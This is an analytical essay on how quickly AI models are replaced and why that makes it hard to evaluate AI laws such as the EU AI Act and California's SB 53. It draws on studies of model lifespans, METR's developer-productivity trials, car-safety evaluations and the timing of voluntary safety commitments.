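Scientists have tended to keep using a model for years, but that period is getting shorter. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) tracked 62 language models across more than 108,000 papers that cited them between 2019 and 2025. An AI classifier separated the papers that used a model from those that only mentioned it. Trišović fitted a curve to each model's yearly uses and defined the model's lifespan as the time the curve stayed at or above half its peak.

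With each later release year, lifespans were 23% shorter and models reached their peak 27% sooner. At that rate, a model from 2023 would have about 35% of the lifespan of one from 2019 (0.77^4 = 0.35). The average time to peak fell from 4.0 years for models released in 2019 to 1.5 years for those released in 2023. Release year predicted lifespan much better than a model's size, its design, or whether its weights were open.

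The figures for recent models are the least certain. A model from 2023 has at most three yearly counts, and the type of curve Trišović used can pass exactly through any three points. The lifespan estimates also exclude models whose use was still rising, which may remove the longest-lived recent ones. But the trend was only modestly weaker when Trišović left out the newest models, so these problems probably don't explain the whole trend.

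If the trend continues, an evaluator who uses past turnover to plan a study will underestimate how many times the models change before the study ends. However, the lifespans in science are not directly comparable with the half-lives on OpenRouter, because papers appear months after the research and a lifespan includes the rise to the peak as well as the decline.

### How much turnover fits into a three-year study

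Suppose an evaluator tests models when a law takes effect and again three years later. If turnover continues at its recent pace, the study would span:

| Measure | Typical length | Number in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Interval between Opus releases in 2026 | About 8 weeks | About 19 |
| Half-life of a frontier version's revenue share | About 12 weeks | 13 |
| Median service life of a version | 16 months | 2.25 |
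| Life of an offshore platform | 25 years | 0.12 |

Three years is 2.25 times the 16-month service life, so the evaluator probably can't run the second test on the same versions. About half of the versions released on the first day would be gone after 16 months, and most of the others would probably be gone before the three years ended. A company that changed models only when it had to, every 16 months, would be using its third by the end.

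Developers do not retire the same proportion of versions every month. Retirements cluster, and Anthropic's current models all have a guaranteed first year. It would therefore be wrong to treat 2.25 as a number of halvings and conclude that 21% of the versions would remain.

The 13 half-lives do represent halvings, and taken literally they leave almost nothing:

```
(1/2)^13 = 1/8,192 = about 0.012% of the original share
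```

This number is not a usable forecast. Zhang and colleagues measured the decline over roughly a version's first year, and their whole dataset covers 138 weeks, 18 short of three years. A typical version would also leave service after about six half-lives, reducing its share to zero. For versions that stay in service longer, the decline may slow, because customers who switch easily leave first and those who remain may have reasons to stay, as in translation. It is safer to conclude that a leading version will lose nearly all its share of a market like OpenRouter within the first year, so a test from the start of the study will describe very little of what customers buy in the second and third years.

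In the EU, a study short enough to avoid the problem would have ended long before enforcement began. To cover no larger a share of a model's service life than a three-year study covers of a platform's, it would have to end after about two months.

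## When findings describe models no longer in use

Few studies of a law could finish in two months, so most will report on models that many customers have already stopped using. Such a study can still have internal validity if it correctly measures the law's effect on the models, companies and period it covers. How well its findings apply to today's models depends on its temporal validity, the degree to which a finding from one time holds at a later time.

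A person who relies on an old estimate can be wrong for either reason, and the two errors add up:

```
estimate − effect now = (estimate − effect then)
                        + (effect then − effect now)
```

Suppose an evaluator estimates that a law reduced the rate of harmful answers by three percentage points in 2026, and the estimate is exactly right. If the law reduces the rate by only one point among the models of 2028, anyone who uses the estimate that year will overstate the effect by two points. A larger sample or a better comparison group would not correct this, because it would reduce only the error in estimating the 2026 effect, which is already zero.

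*The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference* (Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel, 2025) argues that an emphasis on internal validity has allowed researchers to neglect external validity, which is whether a finding holds in other settings. Temporal validity, one kind of external validity, is whether a finding holds at a later time.

### Munger's argument

The political scientist Kevin Munger thinks that this problem threatens much of social science, and research on online behaviour most of all. The argument in Munger (2019), *Knowledge Decays*, runs roughly as follows:

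1. A well-run study measures an effect in one context, with particular people and conditions at a particular time.
2. To apply the result in a different context, a researcher must know which differences between the two would alter the effect, and must have observed cases with the relevant features.
3. People always apply a finding after the study, so the context they need to know about is in the future.
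4. The future will contain features that did not exist during the study and that nobody could have predicted from its data.
5. Past data alone therefore can't guarantee that a finding still holds, however much data there is.

Munger illustrates the fourth premise with censorship in the Middle East. Governments there used to secure favourable news coverage by censoring the media, but this stopped working once enough people had camera phones and internet access. Research done before people had smartphones could not have measured how they would change the effect of censorship.

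The second premise is easier to see with numbers. When the mix of subjects changes, researchers often recalculate an average effect with new weights. Say a law reduces harmful answers by four points in chatbots and by one point in coding agents, and people move from chatbots to agents:

```
effect = sum of (share of use × effect) over all types of model

then:  0.7 × (−4) + 0.3 × (−1) = −3.1 points
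now:   0.3 × (−4) + 0.7 × (−1) = −1.9 points
```

This works because the study included both types. If a new type of model now accounts for half of use, chatbots for 20% and coding agents for 30%, the sum becomes −1.1 + 0.5 × (unknown), where the unknown is the new type's effect, which can't be calculated from the old data.

The calculation also assumes that the effect on each type has stayed the same. Munger writes that a single study would be enough only if neither the population nor the effect changed. In real social research both change, so Munger recommends frequent studies of a sample that researchers keep up to date.

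Findings often carry over in practice, though they are not guaranteed to. Munger cites a study that used census data from 166 combinations of country and year to predict how the sex of a family's first two children affects whether the parents have more. The predictions were generally unbiased when they drew on more than 50 of these combinations. They would still have failed under a strictly enforced two-child limit, because the children's sex would then have had no effect. By comparison, evaluators of frontier AI have only four laws to learn from.

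### The reply from mechanisms

*Gnostic notes on temporal validity* (Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues, 2024) responds to a later version of the argument, which it condenses to three steps: applying a finding elsewhere requires knowledge of the target, the target is in the future, and we can't have knowledge of the future.

They think this defines knowledge too narrowly. We expect a light switch to work tomorrow because we understand its mechanism and have reason to think the mechanism won't change. We are assuming the mechanism will stay the same, but every causal study makes assumptions. Even a randomised trial normally assumes that treating one participant doesn't affect another's outcome. On this view, researchers should look for assumptions that are reasonable for the case they are studying.

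Knowing a mechanism can also help a researcher see why a finding might stop holding. Jang and colleagues draw on the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that relationships in economic data shift partly because people learn and adapt. In their example from surgery, publishing hospitals' death rates is believed to have harmed sicker patients, partly because hospitals could improve their figures by treating healthier ones. A researcher who had seen only that death rates tracked the quality of care would have trusted the published figures too much, but one who thought about the hospitals' incentives might have anticipated the problem.

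A developer's response to the threat of a fine is a mechanism of this kind, and an evaluator can study it. But Lucas thought outsiders could predict people's responses only if the two groups shared a view of the shocks to come, which Jang and colleagues admit is "far from a modest condition". An AI developer may know what its next model can do months before any evaluator does. Mechanisms inside the models are even harder to rely on, because researchers understand much less about why a model refuses a request than about why a switch turns on a light.

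Munger agrees that theory is the best guide to new settings. The two sides differ more over which research is worth paying for. Munger wants more descriptive work, such as regular surveys of how people use social media, because researchers can update it cheaply and can't collect it later. Jang and colleagues think rigorous causal studies are worthwhile even when the results will soon be out of date, because they can reveal mechanisms that last longer than the measured effect. For AI laws, the descriptive records are probably more urgent. An evaluator can work out a mechanism years later if the records exist, but the British offshore studies show how hard it is to make up for a baseline that nobody recorded.

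### Medical papers and retired models

Medical research gives an idea of how often published findings concern models that will soon be unavailable. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the names of AI models from about 61,000 abstracts, then looked up the retirement dates of the 50 most common. This gave 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers. A paper that used two models counted as two mentions.

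In 3,715 of these mentions, or 41.6%, the developer had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. Only 256 mentions (2.9%) were of models already retired at publication. Where a model had a retirement date, the median time from publication to retirement was 538 days and the mean was 546, or about 18 months.

The 41.6% would be higher without open-weight models, which Wolfrath and colleagues treated as never retiring. Among the 6,936 mentions of commercial models with trackable versions, the share is 54%. That share may still rise, because GPT-4o accounted for 1,318 mentions and had no retirement date in their data.

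Most customers would have switched to other models well before those 18 months were up. Of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 57 appeared after Anthropic had retired it.

Retiring a model stops other researchers from repeating an experiment on it, but it doesn't make the finding false. A report that GPT-4 missed a certain diagnosis would still be a useful warning to doctors if its successors missed it too. Wolfrath and colleagues did not test successors, so their count measures how often findings will become impossible to check. The share of findings that no longer hold could be much lower or higher.

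### A trial that aged within months

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has tried to update one of its findings. In Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, it reported a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and the researchers used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI could be used on each. Most of the programmers used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

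The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had predicted that it would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed that it had saved 20%. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

Random assignment gives the trial strong internal validity, although it covered only 16 people. Its temporal validity was always doubtful, and Becker and colleagues warned that future models might speed up the same programmers at the same work. They found evidence for five causes of the slowdown, including the programmers' deep knowledge of their own projects and the tools' low reliability. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. More reliable models would weaken one of these causes, so the slowdown was likely to shrink, though nobody could say how fast.

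METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools and recruiting ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The results appeared in February 2026 in Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. By then, Anthropic had retired both Claude models used in the first trial, the second five days earlier.

| Trial | Programmers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
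|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so these figures alone can't rule out that AI made no difference. METR (2026) considers them unreliable and thinks the real time saving was probably larger. Many programmers had become so used to AI that they refused to join a study in which they would do half their tasks without it. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

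The trial was therefore missing the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Timing the work had become harder too, because programmers worked on something else while an AI agent ran.

METR could not simply repeat the 2025 trial with new models to update its result, because the comparison requires people to do some work without AI, and they were becoming unwilling to do so. An evaluator of an AI law could face a similar problem if companies came to find their old way of working, from before the law, impractical or unacceptable.

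METR has since tried other methods, including a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. Reported increases in the value of their work were smaller, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. METR (2026) warns that such answers may be too high, because participants in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up. The respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial, which found a slowdown, was under way. Both results could be right, since the survey and the trial covered different people doing different work.

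The newest method has no comparison group working without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training script using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This result measures the newer model's advantage over the older one, so it can't update the 2025 estimate, which compared AI with no AI.

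Using a short task helps keep findings from going out of date. In *I still don't think you need to vacuum every week*, Munger calls an experiment more "contained" if researchers can run it quickly relative to how fast its subject changes. An eight-hour task is much more contained than a trial lasting several months, but one fixed task may have little in common with a programmer's ordinary job.

### Two findings about a law

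In a hypothetical example, an evaluator publishes two findings about an AI law in 2026, both correct at the time. The jailbreak finding is that the law made three named models 40% less likely to give hacking instructions when a user disguised the request as fiction. The testing finding is that, because of the law, developers test 90% of new models for dangerous abilities before release, up from 50%.

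The testing finding is more likely to last than the jailbreak finding. It concerns developers, which usually outlast their models, and the duty behind it applies again at each release. The jailbreak finding depends on particular model weights and a particular trick. A new training method could bring the weakness back or remove it for reasons unrelated to the law, and users could find another way to disguise their requests.

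This is only a presumption, because developers might carry the jailbreak fix into every later model, while the testing could become a formality. The testing finding is also weaker evidence about safety, because a developer can test a model, find a serious problem and release it anyway.

Even if developers keep testing, the law may not remain the reason. By 2029 their customers or insurers might demand tests too:

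| Year | Tested with the law | Tested without it | Effect of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| 2029 | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

In this example, testing has spread while the law's effect has nearly disappeared. An evaluator who checked only whether developers still tested their models would wrongly conclude that the 2026 estimate was still accurate.

To find out whether the jailbreak finding has lasted, an evaluator would try the original trick and new variants on successor models, and ask the developers whether they kept the fix. If the original trick fails but a variant with a slightly different story works, the narrow finding still holds but has lost most of its practical value.

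For the testing finding, the evaluator would need dated records from several model generations showing how long each test took, what access the testers had and whether the developer delayed or changed a release because of the results. If developers still tested 90% of models but had cut the testing time from twenty days to three, an evaluator who looked only at the percentage would miss the decline.

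Researchers would need to see a change in legal pressure to show that the law was still causing developers to test their models. If a court suspended the law and developers tested their next models less, that would be good evidence that the legal duty had been sustaining the testing. If they tested as much as before, the law might have stopped mattering, or it might have created a habit that no longer needed enforcement. Internal documents explaining why developers tested could help show which had happened.

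## Separating a law's effect from a new model generation

When a law takes effect, the models tested afterwards usually differ from the earlier ones in two ways: they are subject to the law, and they are newer. An evaluator can write this as a simple equation:

```
y = a + gG + kL

y = the outcome, such as the share of harmful requests a model answers
a = its level for the old generation without the law
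G = 1 for the new generation, 0 for the old one
L = 1 if the law applies, 0 if it doesn't
g = the effect of the new generation
k = the effect of the law
```

In a hypothetical example, the leading models answer 20% of harmful requests before the law and 10% after it. If a new generation of models arrives at the same time as the law, the evaluator knows only that the two together lowered the share by 10 percentage points. The law might account for the whole fall or for none of it. It might even have raised the share by five points while the new generation lowered it by 15.

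### Retesting the old models

To divide the fall between the law and the new generation, the evaluator needs a case in which only one of them has changed. Suppose some of the old models are still in service after the law takes effect, and on a retest they answer 18% of the requests:

| | Without the law | With the law |
|---|---|---|
| Old generation | 20% | 18% |
| New generation | Never observed | 10% |

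```
law:         k = 18 − 20 = −2 points
generation:  g = 10 − 18 = −8 points
```

With 1,000 attempts in each test, a two-point difference has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so the evaluator couldn't rule out that the law did nothing. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 12,000 attempts in each test, and more if many of them are variants of the same request.

The calculation also depends on how the new models would have behaved without the law, which is the empty cell in the table. The equation gives 12% for this cell because it assumes that the law lowers the share by two points in both generations. But for the old models, a two-point drop was also a cut of one tenth. If the law also cut the new models' share by one tenth, that share would have been 11.1% without the law, and the law's effect on them is 1.1 points.

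On this second assumption, the law's share of the ten-point fall depends on which effect is subtracted first. Subtracting the law's effect first gives the law two points (20 to 18), while subtracting the new generation's effect first leaves the law 1.1 (11.1 to 10). Kahane faced a similar choice in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* when dividing credit among car safety devices. In one illustration, energy-absorbing steering columns, seat belts and air bags together prevent 619 of 1,000 deaths. Kahane removes the newest device first and credits air bags with 129 of the lives saved, but notes that another order could divide the same total differently. For AI, the 1.1-point figure is more useful to a legislator who wants to know how the law affects models now on sale.

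### When the law does not act alike on both generations

A model's weights stay the same when a law takes effect. If an old model behaves differently on a retest, the developer must have changed something around it, such as its standing instructions or the filters that check its answers. The developer may have made that change for commercial reasons, in which case the law didn't cause the difference. A new model can also differ in its training.

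The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. For general-purpose systems that people could misuse in this way, it suggests safeguards including data cleaning, refusal training, guardrails on users' prompts and content filters. A developer can add a filter to a model already in service, but cleaning the training data only helps models that the developer has yet to train, and refusal training produces a new version. If developers comply mainly through training, the old models will barely change on a retest, and the evaluator will credit the new generation with improvements that the law caused.

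An extra term in the equation allows for this:

```
y = a + gG + kL + hGL

h = the law's additional effect on the new generation
law's effect on new models = k + h
```

There are now four unknowns and three measurements. If the new models would have answered 16% of the requests without the law, then the law lowered the share they answered by six points and the change of generation lowered it by four. If they would have answered 10% anyway, the law had no effect on them. Both cases fit the measured 20%, 18% and 10%. The second is plausible too, since a developer might put a strict filter on a weak old model while its new model already refuses most harmful requests.

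Some laws deliberately treat old and new models differently. The EU, for example, set a later enforcement date for general-purpose models that were already on the market. The 2026 amendments also clarify an exemption for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that covers uses such as safety components in machinery. If a developer has sold even one unit of a system before the rules apply, it can keep selling that type without meeting them, as long as the design stays unchanged. If the design changes significantly, all the duties apply.

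This exemption prevents the retest from separating g from k. After the rules begin, L is still 0 for the old designs and is 1 for the new ones, so comparing them on the same day gives g + k again. The exemption also gives companies a reason to keep old designs unchanged. The law could then slow turnover, and G would partly depend on L.

Requirements can differ even among new models. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must have independent outsiders test their new frontier models, but Kodama and Chen note an exception for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer". Because the exempt models are selected for their safety, comparing them with the others wouldn't show what the testing achieved.

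### Releases around the two start dates

The major releases around the start of the EU's duties (2 August 2025) and of California's SB 53 (1 January 2026) include:

| Law | Release | Date | Distance from the start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 24 days before |
| EU AI Act | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 3 days after |
| EU AI Act | OpenAI's GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 5 days after |
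| SB 53 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 44 days before |
| SB 53 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 38 days before |
| SB 53 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 21 days before |
| SB 53 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 35 days after |

The European case is close to the worst possible for separating the two effects. An evaluator who tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models on 1 August and again on 8 August would have tested different models under different rules. The law could account for some of the difference even though the developers must have done nearly all the training before the duties began. The EU had adopted the Act more than a year earlier, so the developers could have trained the new models with it in mind.

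California's law looks much easier to study. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released a flagship model shortly before it took effect, and none of them released another until five weeks after. In the eight weeks from 11 December to 5 February, an evaluator could have tested the same three models before and after the start date. G would have stayed at 0 throughout, so any change in the results would have come from the law or from something else that happened over the new year.

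The law could change little in those weeks because it does not require developers to alter models they already sell. The comparison would probably show no difference, and we could infer very little from that about the models the same companies trained later in 2026.

### When progress speeds up

Nobody can observe how the new generation would have behaved without the law, but an evaluator might estimate this from the trend across earlier generations, as in an interrupted time series. This works only if, without the law, the new models would have improved at the same pace as earlier ones.

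Anthropic's models are probably improving faster than they used to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that they are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace. The estimate draws on eleven weeks of work with internal data and about fifteen interviews with staff.

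Suppose, hypothetically, that models complete 30% of the tasks in a hacking test when a law takes effect, and that this share had been rising by ten points a year. A year later it is 45%. If m is the pace of progress relative to the old trend, then:

```
expected without the law = 30 + 10m
effect of the law        = 45 − (30 + 10m) = 15 − 10m
```

| Pace without the law (m) | Expected share | Estimated effect |
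|---|---|---|
| 1 (the old trend continues) | 40% | +5 points |
| 1.3 | 43% | +2 points |
| 2 | 50% | −5 points |
| 3 | 60% | −15 points |

An evaluator who extends the old trend will conclude that the law made the models more dangerous. But if the pace of progress has doubled for other reasons, the law made them less dangerous by the same amount. Across METR's range for the pace, the law's estimated effect varies from slightly harmful to highly beneficial, even without allowing for error in the hacking test.

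The same mistake can make a law look better than it is. If developers' safety training improves twice as fast as before, the share of harmful requests that models answer will fall below its old trend, and the drop will look like the law's effect even if the law did nothing. We can't tell from METR's figure how likely that is, because it measures performance on tasks with clear answers, and safety training may improve at a different pace.

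Much of METR's public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that scores on that index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) puts the figure at 1.4 when other developers' models are included. An evaluator would therefore have to choose m from a wide range, and the choice could decide whether the law appears to have worked.

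Evaluators could fit a new, steeper trend from October 2025 and extend it to estimate SB 53's effect, but they would have only three months of readings from before the law took effect, covering a handful of major releases. They can't do this for the EU's duties, which began two months before the pace changed, so there are no readings at the new pace without them. The trend may also steepen further. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

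Outsiders may also struggle to tell that the trend has changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest that capability jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise grew at its old rate. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models count against that account. An evaluator without those scores could mistake a faster pace for a single jump, and could even suspect that SB 53 caused it, since the law took effect about three months before Mythos appeared. Outsiders also cannot fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

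AI progress had changed pace before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability, apparently driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a person. METR originally found that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* describes the 2026 update, in which the time horizon grew much faster among models released from 2024 onwards. If it now grows tenfold a year, a forecast based on the old trend would be too low by a factor of about three after one year.

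METR suspected in its original report that the trend had changed, but it had only six data points for the faster trend. Someone evaluating a law at that time would have had to choose between the two trends without knowing which was right.

### A law that changes during the study

The equation treats the law as a switch that is either off or on. The AI Act has been more like a row of switches, and the July 2026 amendments moved several of them:

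| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for general-purpose models |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement begins for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans apply, and older generative systems must mark their output as AI-made |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for systems with high-risk uses (previously August 2026) |
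| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems in regulated products (previously August 2027) |

An evaluator who planned to measure high-risk systems in July 2026 and again a year later would now run the second test before the duties had started. The first test might still be useful as a baseline, though its results would reflect changes companies had already made to prepare for the original date.

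The amendments left the main duties for general-purpose models unchanged but widened the AI Office's authority over applications that a company builds on models from its own corporate group, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. They also set out how the Office can inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding and impose fines. These changes took effect six days before the Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models. If developers became more careful that summer, an evaluator couldn't tell from the dates alone whether the amendments or the enforcement powers were responsible.

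The two new bans cover sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. They apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados. The duty to mark AI-made output began in August for new generative systems but four months later for those already on the market. Comparing the two groups that autumn would have meant comparing new systems under the duty with old systems not yet under it, which again gives only the sum g + k.

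Companies used to have a duty to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The amendments replaced it with a lighter duty to take measures that support such understanding, so a survey of staff training in 2025 and 2027 would span two versions of the same article. Even a careful summary of the amendments can lead an evaluator to miss this change. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the Act, concludes that nothing already in force was rolled back.

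One response is to give each change its own L and its own k. This is sensible when the dates are far apart or when duties reach different companies at different times, but estimating each extra effect requires data from a period in which nothing else changed. With major releases arriving every few weeks, there may be fewer such periods than amendments.

### Adjusting for capability

If new models differ from old ones mainly in capability, it seems natural to measure capability and adjust for it. The evaluator replaces G with a score, C, and compares models of equal capability with and without the law:

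```
y = a + cC + kL
```

Adjusting for capability requires a scale that means the same thing for both generations, which is itself a problem. But even with a perfect scale, the results would be misleading if the law changes capability. For instance, removing dangerous material from the training data makes a model less able to help with the harmful task. A developer might also cancel or delay its most capable model because of a law.

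Suppose a law reduces successful attempts at a harmful task in two ways. Better refusals lower the success rate by three points. The law also lowers the models' capability score by five points, and each point of capability adds 0.8 points to the success rate:

```
through refusals:                −3
through capability:  −5 × 0.8 =  −4
total effect of the law:         −7 points
estimate after adjustment:       −3 points
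```

The evaluator removed four of the seven points by comparing only models of equal capability. The remaining −3 is correct, but it measures only how much the law changes the behaviour of equally capable models. A legislator who wants to know whether the law reduced the danger needs the −7.

Even the −3 will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the law lowers capability at every company it covers. A covered model can then be as capable as an uncovered one only if something else, such as a larger research budget, made up for the loss. If companies with larger budgets also have better safety teams, part of the gap between the two models will reflect the budget but look like an effect of the law.

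Leaving capability out is also a problem, because the estimate then includes everything else that improved between generations. A better compromise is to adjust for something the law can't have changed, such as each developer's computing power before the law was proposed. This would account for some of the differences between companies but only a little of the progress between generations, especially as METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic.

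### How car safety studies separate the two

Car makers also bring out a new version of most models every year, but the old cars stay on the road. Kahane (2014) relied on this overlap in *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control*, a study for the US road safety agency, NHTSA. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding. For each of 59 passenger car models that had gained the device, Kahane compared up to three model years just before the change with up to three just after it.

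The study counted fatal crashes in which the car rolled over, and set them against fatal crashes that the device could hardly have prevented, such as those in which another vehicle hit a stationary car. The second group adjusts for how many of the cars were on the road and how much people drove them:

```
with the device:      98 rollovers / 986 other crashes   = 0.099
without it:          353 rollovers / 1,437 other crashes = 0.246

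0.099 / 0.246 = 0.40, a fall of about 60%
```

The 95% confidence interval is 49% to 68%. For pickup trucks, vans and SUVs the fall was 74%.

Kahane used a short range of years because a car maker might have redesigned the model several times over a longer one. Some vehicles gained rollover curtains, a kind of air bag, at the same time as stability control. Kahane left these out of the rollover analysis because G and L in the equation had changed together. This removed only one of the 59 car models but 19 of the 54 trucks, vans and SUVs. An earlier study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used a similar rule. According to a summary by US DOT, the federal transport department, it included only vehicles that gained stability control with no other significant design change. An evaluator of AI models who applied that rule would have almost no models left to study, since a new generation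 changes nearly everything at once.

Kahane also looked at collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. In most of these the driver hadn't lost control, so stability control should make little difference, and the study found no significant effect. AI evaluators could use the same check. If models' translation improved as much as their refusals after a law on dangerous capabilities, the new generation is the more likely cause.

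Slow vehicle turnover makes it harder to measure a safety device's effect with a simple before-and-after comparison of all traffic. Sivinski (2014), in *The Effect of ESC on Passenger Vehicle Rollover Fatality Trends*, found no significant fall in the overall rate of rollover deaths relative to other traffic deaths over several years, but an obvious decline among newer vehicles in the types of rollover that electronic stability control (ESC) is meant to prevent. So many old cars were still on the road that the simple comparison would have missed most of the benefit.

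Car safety findings also seem to last. NHTSA repeats its evaluations with later vehicles where it can, and Kahane reports that the effectiveness of seat belts, frontal air bags and stability control has remained quite stable.

However, the 60% is the effect of the device and not of the law that required it. BMW first offered stability control on model year 1998 cars, while the federal requirement was phased in from model year 2009 and covered all new light vehicles from 2012. Most of the cars in the study had the device because their makers chose to fit it. If 80% of new cars would have had it even without the requirement, making it universal would have reduced these rollovers by only about 23%:

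```
without the requirement:  0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.52
with the requirement:     0.40
reduction:                (0.52 − 0.40) / 0.52 = 23%
```

The nearest equivalent for AI may be a comparison between two versions of the same model. Developers sometimes keep a "helpful only" version with minimal safeguards, and Kodama and Chen say the EU's Code may require that evaluators get access to such versions. If the helpful-only version answers 60% of harmful requests and the released version answers 10%, the difference of 50 percentage points is due to the safeguards and not to a change of generation. This comparison would miss any effect of data cleaning, because both versions share the same training data. The evaluator would also have to find out which safeguards the developer would have added without the law.

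## Voluntary commitments and compliance before a law applies

Even if an evaluator could remove the effect of a new model generation, they would still need a "before" measurement that the law had not already influenced, which is hard to find for frontier AI. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, more than two years before California required one. A study that starts on the day the law took effect will find several developers already doing much of what the law requires.

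### Why companies act early

If a developer hires outside testers in June because a bill will require them from January, that is anticipatory compliance. The improvement in testing is part of the law's effect, even though the law isn't in force yet. Companies changed some of their data practices before the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, began to apply in 2018.

Another developer might hire the same testers in the same month because its customers want them. It would have done so without the bill, so an evaluator shouldn't credit the law with the hiring. Outsiders can usually see that both companies hired testers, but not their reasons.

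Legislators can also write existing practice into law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes much of SB 53 as codifying what major companies already claim to do. In this case the practice helped to cause the law, as Anthropic (2026) had hoped when it wrote its framework. Such a law may change little at the leading companies when it takes effect, but it could improve practices at companies that lag behind or stop the leaders from weakening theirs later.

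Some commitments are harder to classify. In 2023 a group of AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House and said they intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*). The companies had future rules in mind, but no particular law. A company might also make a promise to persuade legislators that they don't need to act. Whether that promise belongs in the counterfactual depends on what "without the law" means. The company might have promised nothing if legislators had never considered a law, but it would probably have made the promise anyway if they had debated a bill and rejected it.

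### From the White House to SB 53

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies make commitments to the White House (eight more join in September, and Apple in July 2024) |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its first safety framework |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign commitments at the AI summit in Seoul |
| June 2024 | The EU adopts the AI Act |
| January 2025 | A California senator introduces SB 53 |
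| Early 2025 | The Seoul signatories' frameworks are due |
| July 2025 | The EU's Code of Practice is ready |
| August 2025 | The EU's duties for general-purpose models begin |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |

The White House commitments covered eight areas, including testing, the security of model weights and public reporting. The Seoul commitments were more specific about severe risks. Each company agreed to publish a framework with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below those thresholds, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in France, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

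By late 2025 at least twelve companies had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The companies had several reasons to act in 2025, since their Seoul deadline fell early in the year, the EU's duties began in August, and SB 53 was moving through the legislature. Crediting SB 53 with the whole increase would ignore the promise that many of these companies had made at Seoul eight months before the bill was introduced.

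The Code of Practice is also voluntary, but the Act behind it is binding. The European Commission received the final text of the Code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warns that regulators may scrutinize companies more closely if they don't follow the Code. Signing it is therefore weak evidence of what a company would have done without the Act.

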